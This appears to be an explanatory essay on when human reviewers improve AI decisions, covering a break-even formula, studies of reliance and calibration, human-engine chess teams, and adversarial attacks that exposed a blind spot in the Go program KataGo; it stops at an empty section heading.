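# How long humans remain useful in checking AI outputs

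## When a human check adds value, and how it is measured

In human review of AI output, an AI system proposes an answer and a person either accepts it or overrides it with a different one. Bail judges do this with computer-generated risk scores, and radiologists with software that reads scans. Institutions keep a person in this role largely because they assume a reviewer will catch some of the AI's mistakes. Reviewers usually do, but they also override some correct answers, so the check improves the result only if the gain from catching mistakes outweighs the loss from overriding correct answers.

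As AI systems get better, reviewers have fewer errors to find and more good answers they could make worse, so a check that once helped can start to do harm even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

### Better than what?

Whether a reviewer helps depends on the baseline. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Complementarity is a harder standard, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, make the same distinction and call complementarity "synergy". In the experiments they pooled, human-AI teams on average did worse than the better of the two alone.

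People can do much better with AI advice than without it (a large augmentation effect) and still do worse than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from earlier research on spotting fake hotel reviews. People judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly on their own and 74.6% with AI advice, while the AI alone judged 87.0% correctly. The advice raised human accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, but the team was still 12.4 points less accurate than the AI. The paper tabulated eight such tasks from studies of AI systems that explain their advice, and none showed complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

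A study without an AI-alone condition cannot establish complementarity, even if the advice helped a great deal. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) therefore rejected any test task that could not supply scores for the human, the AI and the two together. Augmentation remains the relevant measure where law or ethics forbids full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, because using the AI alone is not an option.

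### The break-even condition

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. The final answer can then be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *f*), or the AI was wrong and the reviewer fixed it, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*c*. So

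team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*: the errors removed minus the errors introduced. This is positive only if

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, and it rises steeply as *a* approaches 1. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes one in ten of its right answers has a *c*/*f* of 5.

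| AI accuracy | Ratio *c*/*f* needed | Team accuracy with this reviewer | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 2.3 | 78.0% | +8.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 86.0% | −4.0 points |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

This reviewer helps until the AI reaches about 83% accuracy, where *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *f*), and does harm above that. At 99% accuracy, the AI gives 99 right answers for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than about one in 99 right answers to improve the results overall.

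In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this result for yes-or-no questions. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, and the final decision always follows any answer they agree on, the team is more accurate than either alone exactly when the reviewer's overrides are right more often than wrong. Anyone who logs overrides and later learns the true answers can test this by counting the right and wrong ones.

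Their data from clinical studies show why the share of errors caught is a poor guide by itself. In each study, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI corrected 203 of its 306 errors (66%), but they also changed 249 of its 1,242 right answers (20%) to wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates was 3.3, below the 4.1 needed to match the AI's accuracy, so accuracy fell from the AI's 80% to 77%. Endoscopists examining video of bowel lesions with a real AI tool corrected only 42% of its errors, but they improved on its accuracy because they spoiled just 5.5% of its right answers. Their ratio was 7.6, and they needed only 2.7. Their final diagnoses were right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 77% for the endoscopists alone.

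The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed traits of a reviewer, but they probably are not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on people supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if vigilance does fade that quickly, a more accurate AI would raise the ratio needed and also lower *c*, because reviewers would see failures less often.

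The formula also counts all errors alike. If each error the reviewer removes would have cost *k* times as much as each one the reviewer introduces, the required ratio shrinks by a factor of *k*. With an AI at 99% and *k* at 20, the ratio needed is about 5, which the reviewer in the table just meets. A human check can therefore pay its way in high-stakes work while lowering plain accuracy, provided the overrides fall on the costly errors. (What the check costs in time is another matter.)

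### Why the option to accept does not protect the team

In principle, the freedom to override the AI should never make a team less accurate, because a reviewer can always accept every answer and get a team accuracy of exactly *a*. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the AI's recommendation and the human's, knows how likely each is to be right in that kind of case, and follows the one more likely to be right. On average, this decision-maker does at least as well as the better of the two sources, because always following that source is one of the available choices.

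Real reviewers do not know those odds, and they can do worse than the AI alone only by wrongly overriding it. If *f* is zero, team accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is never below *a*. Accepting a wrong answer misses a chance to improve on the AI but does not lower accuracy below the AI's.

This clears up a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe in the experimental literature. Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people trusted it too little. Yet most of the teams' mistakes were wrong AI answers that people had accepted, which suggests too much trust. Both can be true, because accepting wrong answers explains why a team failed to beat its AI, but only overriding correct ones can explain why it did worse.

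Guo and colleagues split the gap between a reviewer's performance and ideal performance into two parts. A reviewer may accept the AI's answer too often or too rarely overall, or may accept it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is might fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix because reviewers need some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

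Evidence from American courts suggests that many experienced professionals lack that ability, at least for the predictions their job requires. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's advice on whether to release each defendant. It measured how often the defendants each judge released missed court or were arrested again, and compared this misconduct rate with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Overrides raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones.

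The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts that it did not have. Requiring judges to always follow the algorithm would therefore have improved the decisions of most of them but worsened those of the best tenth. The comparison relies on an estimate, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the result held under several estimation methods. It also fits an earlier review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which concluded that people are usually wrong about when to depart from algorithmic advice.

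### One hundred items

The remaining vocabulary is easiest to see in a small example. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions that an AI and a person answer separately, with these invented results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Human wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Shi and colleagues call the 8 items that only the human gets right the "opportunity" and the 18 that only the AI gets right the "risk". Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 62 + 8 + 18 = 88 items right. This figure is the oracle accuracy, the highest score anyone can reach by choosing between the two answers. Here it is 8 points above the AI's score alone.

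How much a human could add depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes, which can't be determined from their totals of 70 and 80. With those totals, the opportunity could be anywhere from zero, if the person failed on all 20 questions the AI got wrong and ten others, to 20, if the person got all 20 of the AI's errors right.

Routing means deciding item by item whether to use the AI's answer or the human's. Some papers call it hybridisation or deferral. Giving the human an opportunity item gains a point, and giving them a risk item loses one. Deciding the 26 disagreements by coin toss would on average gain 4 points and lose 9, for a score of 75.

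Unlike a router, a reviewer sees the AI's answer and may change their mind. Suppose our reviewer drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one on 2 of the 8 opportunity items. This is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when the reviewer would have done better unaided. Suppose the reviewer also keeps a wrong answer on 3 of the 18 risk items. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI output that is right. The team scores 80 + 6 − 3 = 83. The reviewer has corrected 6 of the AI's 20 errors (*c* = 6/20) and overturned 3 of its 80 right answers (*f* = 3/80). The ratio of *c* to *f* is 8, and the break-even ratio for an AI that is 80% accurate is 4. If the reviewer had ignored the AI, the ratio would have been under 2 and the score 70.

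*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the person's first answer was right, as this section does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of wrong advice, which would add the 12 items that both the person and the AI got wrong. The narrower count is better for measuring what a reviewer adds, since the person had no better answer to offer on those 12 items.

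### Confidence as a guide

A router usually uses confidence to decide which answer to trust. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, for instance, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and the human verdict otherwise. Such rules depend on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated source gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.

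Calibration is not enough for a router to pick out errors. The AI's confidence must also be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. An AI that reported 80% confidence on every one of the 100 items above would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the 20 errors.

A deeper difficulty is that confidence can be accurate over all items but badly off on those where an override is possible. Suppose the person in the example reports 70% confidence on every item, which is also perfectly calibrated. On the 26 items where the AI disagrees, the person is right 8 times, or 31%. More generally, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers will in some situations do worse than the less accurate source, unless the rule in effect always follows the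 same source. Averaging the probabilities fails in this way, and so does trusting whoever is more confident.

The theorem leaves one safe rule, which is for the reviewer to override the AI only when it makes an obvious blunder. This can do no harm, because a calibrated source that is completely certain is right whatever the other source says. Any other rule needs a further basis, such as records of how the human and the AI have done on the same items.

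### Changed inputs and mixed tasks

Such records describe performance on the inputs they were collected from. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use, such as scans from a new type of machine or questions in an unfamiliar format. Shift can change whether a reviewer improves accuracy. A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors but wrongly changes a tenth of its right answers lowers the accuracy of a 90% accurate AI by 4 points. If new inputs cut the AI's accuracy to 70% and leave the reviewer unaffected, the same reviewer raises it by 8 points. The reviewer may also do worse on the new inputs, and then the gain shrinks or disappears. For this reason, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to a particular task and dataset, and a team that achieves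 it on one set of cases may not on the next.

The choice of people matters as much as the choice of inputs, above all in research on "general tasks", which covers many kinds of work and often relies on people who don't specialise in any of them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 items from nine sources. The tasks included answering factual questions, finding answers in long texts and judging whether somebody was being deceptive. More than 420 participants recruited online supplied the human answers, even for graduate-level science questions. Jain and colleagues likewise screened their fact-checkers for general competence and not for skill at checking facts. If such a study finds only a small opportunity, that result may not apply to people outside the group tested. For example, a physicist reviewing the physics questions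 might correct errors that the participants missed.

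## Chess: teams of humans and engines from 1998 to today

Chess provides the longest record of people working with a machine that plays better than they do. A chess engine is a program that searches possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and recommends a move. A person who consults engines during a game but decides which move to play is called a "centaur". Centaurs are reviewing AI output, and their review can be judged by whether they win, draw or lose.

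Engines overtook weaker players before stronger ones. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins's review of a book by the former world champion, reports that Kasparov put the machines of 1977 ahead of all but the top 5% of players. Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and by about 2004 engines were too strong for such matches to be interesting. The human is therefore the weaker member in nearly all the teams described below.

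Elo ratings measure chess players' strength from their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half a point.

### Advanced chess and the freestyle tournaments

Kasparov called his format "advanced chess" and first tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. They played six games with an hour each per game, and both had a PC with chess software. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they tied 3–3. He thought the machine had wiped out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match showed that equal help had narrowed the gap between two people, but no engine played alone, so it could not show whether a human with an engine was stronger than the engine by itself.

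In freestyle chess, a team could include any number of people, engines and computers, and an engine could also play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments on the Playchess server between 2005 and 2008. In the first, according to Kasparov, the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player using a fairly weak laptop.

Two American amateurs playing as "ZackS" won that tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, ordinary club level. They ran four engines (Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger) on three computers. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a colleague rated above 2600 and computers of his own, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player facing that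 gap without computers has an expected score of about 0.3%.

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He found the second result more remarkable. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) still presented this to business readers as a general lesson sixteen years later.

The result supports only part of that lesson. It shows that a team did not need a strong chess player to win, which was a surprise. But the winners took the four-game final by one point, and the losing finalists were also humans working with engines, so the final did not compare a team with an engine playing alone. Nobody measured the quality of any team's process, and Kasparov inferred it from who won. Later freestyle results fit the idea that knowing the engines mattered, since Vasik Rajlich, who programmed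 the engine Rybka, won two of the other seven tournaments.

### What the humans did

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the fullest description of a centaur's work. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, directed the tournament, in which 30 invited players each played one another once over two months. He reports that much of the work came before the game, when players picked openings that led to positions where long-term plans counted or where they knew the opposing engine to be weak. In the tournaments of 2005 to 2008, centaurs had done better in round-robins than in open events with pairings at short notice, and he attributed this to preparation.

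During the game, centaurs ran several engines side by side. Many used Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for balanced judgment and Komodo for endgames. When the engines disagreed, the human decided which to believe or where to look further. This is a form of routing in which the person only chooses among answers from machines. Centaurs also decided how long to spend on each move.

The human players also directed the engine's search. An engine cannot examine every continuation to the same depth, and it may drop a line that looks bad after a few moves. A person who suspects the line is good can enter those moves by hand and make the engine analyse the resulting position.

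Nickel's best example is a win that a centaur missed. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a queen check that led to a winning attack, but several engines scored it as roughly a draw. He trusted them and went into an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, had seen the idea on his own screen while Günes was thinking. In later tests on a four-core PC, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes. But once the tester entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning quiet rook sacrifice in only about half a minute. A human could add something here, but only one who already doubted the engines' evaluation.

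Centaurs also lost points through human handling. They entered their moves manually and lost time on the clock, while an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time for analysis. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), a participant's review of the same tournament, lists five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. Two were mouse slips, one a mistyped move, one an engine bug, and one a bad move in a known drawn endgame. So even a centaur who meant to accept every engine move could do worse than the engine. Five of the tournament's 435 games is a small share, but it matters when the advantage being tested is also small.

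### Centaurs against engines alone

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, is the largest comparison of the quality of play. It used Stockfish 4, an engine from August 2013, to judge games from the 2005–2008 tournaments. It compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone in the same years. A performance was at least 100 moves by one participant in an event or part of a match. About half of the engine performances came from computer tournaments and half from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines.

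Regan ranked the performances in three ways. Two were the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice and the average error per move, which is how much each move worsened the position by Stockfish's scoring. The third adjusted that error for how far ahead or behind the player was, because people make larger errors in lopsided positions.

Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 in the ranking by how often moves matched Stockfish's top choice. They took just under half of the places on both measures of error. The error measures are a better guide to strength, since a good move can differ from Stockfish's top choice. A team that checks several engines may also tend to choose the moves that most engines rank highest, which would raise its matching score without making it stronger.

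The engines' lower error came from the CEGT matches, where they played more accurately than in the other computer events. The CEGT matches in the sample allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move, so thinking time may explain some of the gap. On this evidence, the teams played about as well as the best engines of their day, and possibly a little better given their shorter thinking time.

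Regan's main caveat about his earlier study, which used Rybka 3, was that many of the freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3 might have rated their moves highly simply because the programs were related. He therefore repeated the work with Stockfish, which had existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung when the games were played. He also noted that his analysis rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. He thought it could still detect differences in quality across thousands of moves, even if it misjudged some of them.

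The 2014 Freestyle Battle adds direct results. Participants could decide each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines:

| Engine | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
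| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs won by 53.5 points to 42.5, but they had the advantage of playing White, and so moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Giving each colour equal weight lowers their score to about 54%, which corresponds to roughly 30 Elo points. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

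Differences in hardware make even this lead hard to interpret. Centaurs could use several computers at once, and participants usually had two PCs running for analysis. The centaurs made their entire lead against engines other than Cryptic, and a second computer might account for some of it. They only broke even against Cryptic, a private engine that ran on unusually powerful machines, but that result can't be attributed to hardware alone because Cryptic was also a different program.

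Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29, a point ahead of Maximus (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand was a team of four that included a specialist in opening databases, while Maximus was one man, Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, who played "all by himself" (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014). The extra people evidently gave Intagrand no overwhelming advantage. In 2017, an engine won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur finished third.

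### Which people were good at it

If humans in centaur teams added chess knowledge, stronger players should have made stronger centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this by following the same 112 people across three kinds of games. In conventional games, they played unaided. In centaur games, they consulted engines and chose the moves. In engine games, they selected and tuned an engine beforehand, and the engine played. The sample had 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and only 122 engine games.

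In conventional chess, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. This effect almost disappeared in centaur and engine games. The engine's rating had no detectable effect on the result, probably because everyone could get a top engine cheaply or for free. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

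Krakowski and colleagues found that a different skill did predict results. They measured it by rating each person on earlier centaur or engine events, much as Elo ratings do. In centaur games, a one-standard-deviation advantage on this measure raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, and in engine games it cut the chance of losing by 8.4 points. The skill had no relation to ordinary chess strength in centaur games and a weak negative one in engine games. Because a rating built from past results might predict later ones almost automatically, they also tested the number of different engines a person had used. In centaur games, people who had used more engines lost less often.

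This supports what ZackS had suggested about process, with far more games. But it ranks people against each other and doesn't show whether the best of them played better than an engine alone. The most skilled centaurs might be the ones who interfered least. The analysis also has no variable for computer speed, so someone who always used faster machines would appear more skilled.

Experiments with real players are slow, so Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated teams of a human and an engine. The human's stand-in was Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict the moves of players rated about 1900. The engine was Leela, a network that learned by playing against itself. Neither searched ahead. When they disagreed, a "manager" (a router, in the terms used earlier) chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

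In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equal, scoring 40% and 35% alone. Choosing between them at random gave a score between the two. With a separate Stockfish engine as manager, the team scored 48%. Letting Stockfish search much deeper raised this only to 50%, even though it would have scored 94% at that depth playing for itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein's explanation is that Stockfish picks moves it could follow up well itself, but its weaker teammates have to play the next ones. With a manager trained on game results to pick which teammate to trust in each position, the team reached 54%, although this manager never saw the moves they proposed.

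The researchers then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with stronger versions, adjusting the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about half. Both kinds of manager still scored higher than Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. Yet an "oracle" manager, which could play out each disagreement against the actual opponent before deciding, still made large gains. It rarely chose Maia's moves, so Maia seems to have helped in a few important decisions that the other managers could not identify.

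The pattern resembles what happened in freestyle chess, but it comes only from a model in which no people took part, and real centaurs did much more than choose between two moves. The oracle's gains also overstate what human insight could offer, because the oracle knew how the opponent would reply. It could pick a move that worked only because this opponent was about to make a mistake, and almost any second source of moves would give it some chances to do that.

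### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. People therefore have far more time to question the machine than in freestyle play. The world championship finals also go back to before engines existed. These figures come from CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America:

| Final | Played | Games | Draws |
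|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 105 | 69% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 88% |

The dip at the end is misleading, at least for the 32nd final, where the last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 (97%) were draws.

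Jon Edwards of the United States scored two wins and 14 draws in that final and won the title on a tiebreak over three others with the same score. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he writes that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. He adds that strong correspondence events now regularly finish without a single win.

The 33rd ICCF World Championship final began in late 2022. By 27 November 2023 it had produced 55 draws and no wins, according to the computer chess forum discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023). A month later there were nine wins, but only because one of the players, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died.

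Edwards's earlier games are the best evidence that a person could still find something the engines missed. In a 2017 game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov, he played a bishop move on move 12 that appeared to lose a knight. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that engines still scored it as a mistake after days of analysis. But four moves later, White has a bishop sacrifice that wins by force, and when he started the engine from that position, it confirmed the win. Edwards had written a book about that sacrifice, so he was unusually well placed to suspect it would work.

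Edwards's win against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas depended on his judgment of the endgame. The top choice of the engines of the time was a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Black could then set up a blockade that White could never break. Edwards chose a different rook move that led to an ending he could win. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endings.

He dates the change to the arrival of neural-network engines, which learn from examples how to evaluate positions. A free engine of this kind, based on Leela, won the engine championship in 2019, as Krakowski and colleagues note. Stockfish first used a neural network in version 12, released in September 2020 (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*). In the 32nd final he tried what he regarded as the main remaining human hope, a very slow plan in a position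 with a fixed pawn structure. He needed 37 moves to get his opponent, Sergey Osipov, to make the pawn advance he wanted at that stage. The next step would have taken too long under the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the game ended in a draw.

In his 2023 magazine article, Edwards insists that someone who understands the machine can still beat it, and he challenges players who think they could draw with Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. But he also attributes the recent poor results of Russian players mainly to sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers, and partly credits this for his win over Lobanov. Edwards himself runs two servers that can together examine nearly 100 million positions a second. So by his own account, hardware also played a part in the game that gives him his best example of a human idea.

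### Did human help become useless, or harmful?

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought that human-engine teams were losing their advantage over engines alone. In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a team with a good operator could beat the best engine. In the popular version of the story today, a human adds nothing to the team or makes it worse.

There is good evidence that any benefit humans still add is small. Ordinary chess skill stopped predicting centaur results, an engine won the 2017 freestyle tournament, and correspondence players with powerful computers and days to think now almost always draw. The evidence that humans do net harm is weaker. Mouse slips and lost time do hurt centaurs, but these problems come from the interface and the clock, and correspondence players largely avoid time pressure. One tournament in which the top centaur came third is not enough to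 show that the centaurs would have done better by letting their engines play alone.

None of these comparisons gave both sides the same engine, computers and opening preparation, and added a human to only one side. A match like that would answer the question much more directly. Its games would need to start from openings that give one colour a clear advantage, because otherwise almost every game would be a draw. Each opening would also need to be played twice, with the sides swapping colours.

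Draws make it very hard to measure how much a person adds to an engine. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, held that correct play by both sides should end in a draw (The Spectator, *Lengthy Correspondence*, 2022). If so, a person may find better moves than the engine and still not win, because the opponent's moves are good enough to draw. If 97% of games were draws and centaurs won two-thirds of the rest, they would score about 50.5%, and it would take more than 1,000 games to distinguish that from an even score. A small harm from the person's involvement would be just as hard to detect.

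*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the evidence. It describes a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks on which a human and a machine do better together than either does alone and tasks on which the stronger partner does at least as well by itself. The boundary moves as the machine improves. In chess, choosing individual moves was the first task to cross it. A person now has few chances to improve on the engine's move and many to make it worse, but may still add value by selecting engines, setting them up and deciding what they should analyse.

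This idea is an interpretation of existing studies, not a new measurement. It fits what Krakowski and colleagues found about which skills mattered, but their study did not compare centaurs with engines playing alone, so it cannot show that humans still do the remaining tasks better than engines. The idea also cannot be used to predict when engines will overtake humans at any particular task.

The best estimate is that humans stopped adding a measurable advantage to engines between about 2014 and 2020, depending on how much time they had. In freestyle games lasting a few hours, centaurs last had a recorded lead over engines in 2014. That lead was small enough to have come from luck or hardware, so the advantage could have ended earlier, and by 2017 an engine could win the tournament outright. In correspondence chess, Edwards still won a game from 2017 with ideas that engines had missed, but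 93% of the games in the 2017–2019 final were draws. Stockfish's move to a neural network in 2020 is a reasonable latest date for the end of the measurable advantage. Humans may have kept contributing after that, but game results no longer show it.

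## Unfamiliar inputs: Go programs, shifted test data and questions easy for people

Chess engines now leave people almost no errors to correct in ordinary games. Supporters of human review often reply that ordinary conditions are the wrong test, because an AI system may fail on inputs unlike the examples it learned from, while a person can fall back on general knowledge. If they are right, a reviewer who adds nothing on routine cases could still be useful on unusual ones.

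A human check becomes more valuable when the inputs change only if the reviewer's accuracy falls less than the AI's and the reviewer notices that the input is unusual.

The accuracy requirement holds because the human's accuracy minus the AI's always equals the opportunity minus the risk. Items that both get right cancel out. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 70 − 80 = 8 − 18. So when the AI loses more accuracy than the human does, disagreements shift toward cases where an override would help.

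A reviewer has to notice which cases are unusual in order to treat them differently from routine ones. Suppose nine cases in ten are familiar, and the AI gets 95% of these right while the human gets 80%. On the unusual cases, the AI gets 50% right and the human 70%. The AI alone scores 90.5% overall, and the human alone scores 79%. A reviewer who used their own answer for every unusual case and the AI's for the rest would score 92.5%. But this gain over the AI alone would disappear if the reviewer also mistook about 15% of the familiar cases for unusual ones. If the reviewer spotted only half of the unusual cases, mistaking about 7% of the familiar ones would be enough to cancel the gain.

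A reviewer may also catch an error without realising that the input is unusual. But that skill would also help on familiar inputs, so it isn't a specific reason to expect more from people when conditions change.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs overtook the best human players around 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself.

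This attacker practised only against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit that opponent rather than to play Go well. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. An earlier attacker had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers blocked that tactic with a simple rule and trained again, the new attacker exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring.

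The researchers judged KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. At that setting the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games, even though it lost to human amateurs. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team who ranked one level below the top amateur grade, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy. In games that became public in 2023, he beat KataGo 14 times out of 15, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* notes that he had no direct computer support while playing. Wang and colleagues report that he also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He still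 won when the bot started with nine extra stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Ordinary players can see the danger because the rule for capture is the same for a ring as for any other group. They can follow the ring around the board and count the empty points next to it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the ring was captured. A router that chose the more confident source would have relied on KataGo and lost.

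From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions per move. After more training against repaired versions, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

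Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. One was the developers' own, which by then had run for much longer. For another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and retraining the program against it, nine times over. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, the vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the original kind judged the safety of a group too locally. They then trained new attackers against each program, and these attackers still won often when the programs searched 65,536 positions per move:

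| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 78% |

Retraining reliably protected a program against attacks it had already faced, and it made new attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker still won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The differences between them hardly matter to a human player, but the programs failed to apply what they had learned from one version to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

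Go is therefore a clear case of human accuracy holding up where the AI's collapses. It is weaker evidence that human reviewers would have discovered the problem. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their programs did. People could recognise the error once they knew about it, but it took a program to find it. Someone checking KataGo's moves in normal games would probably gain nothing from watching for rings, but doing so becomes valuable when an opponent is deliberately looking for weaknesses.

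### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

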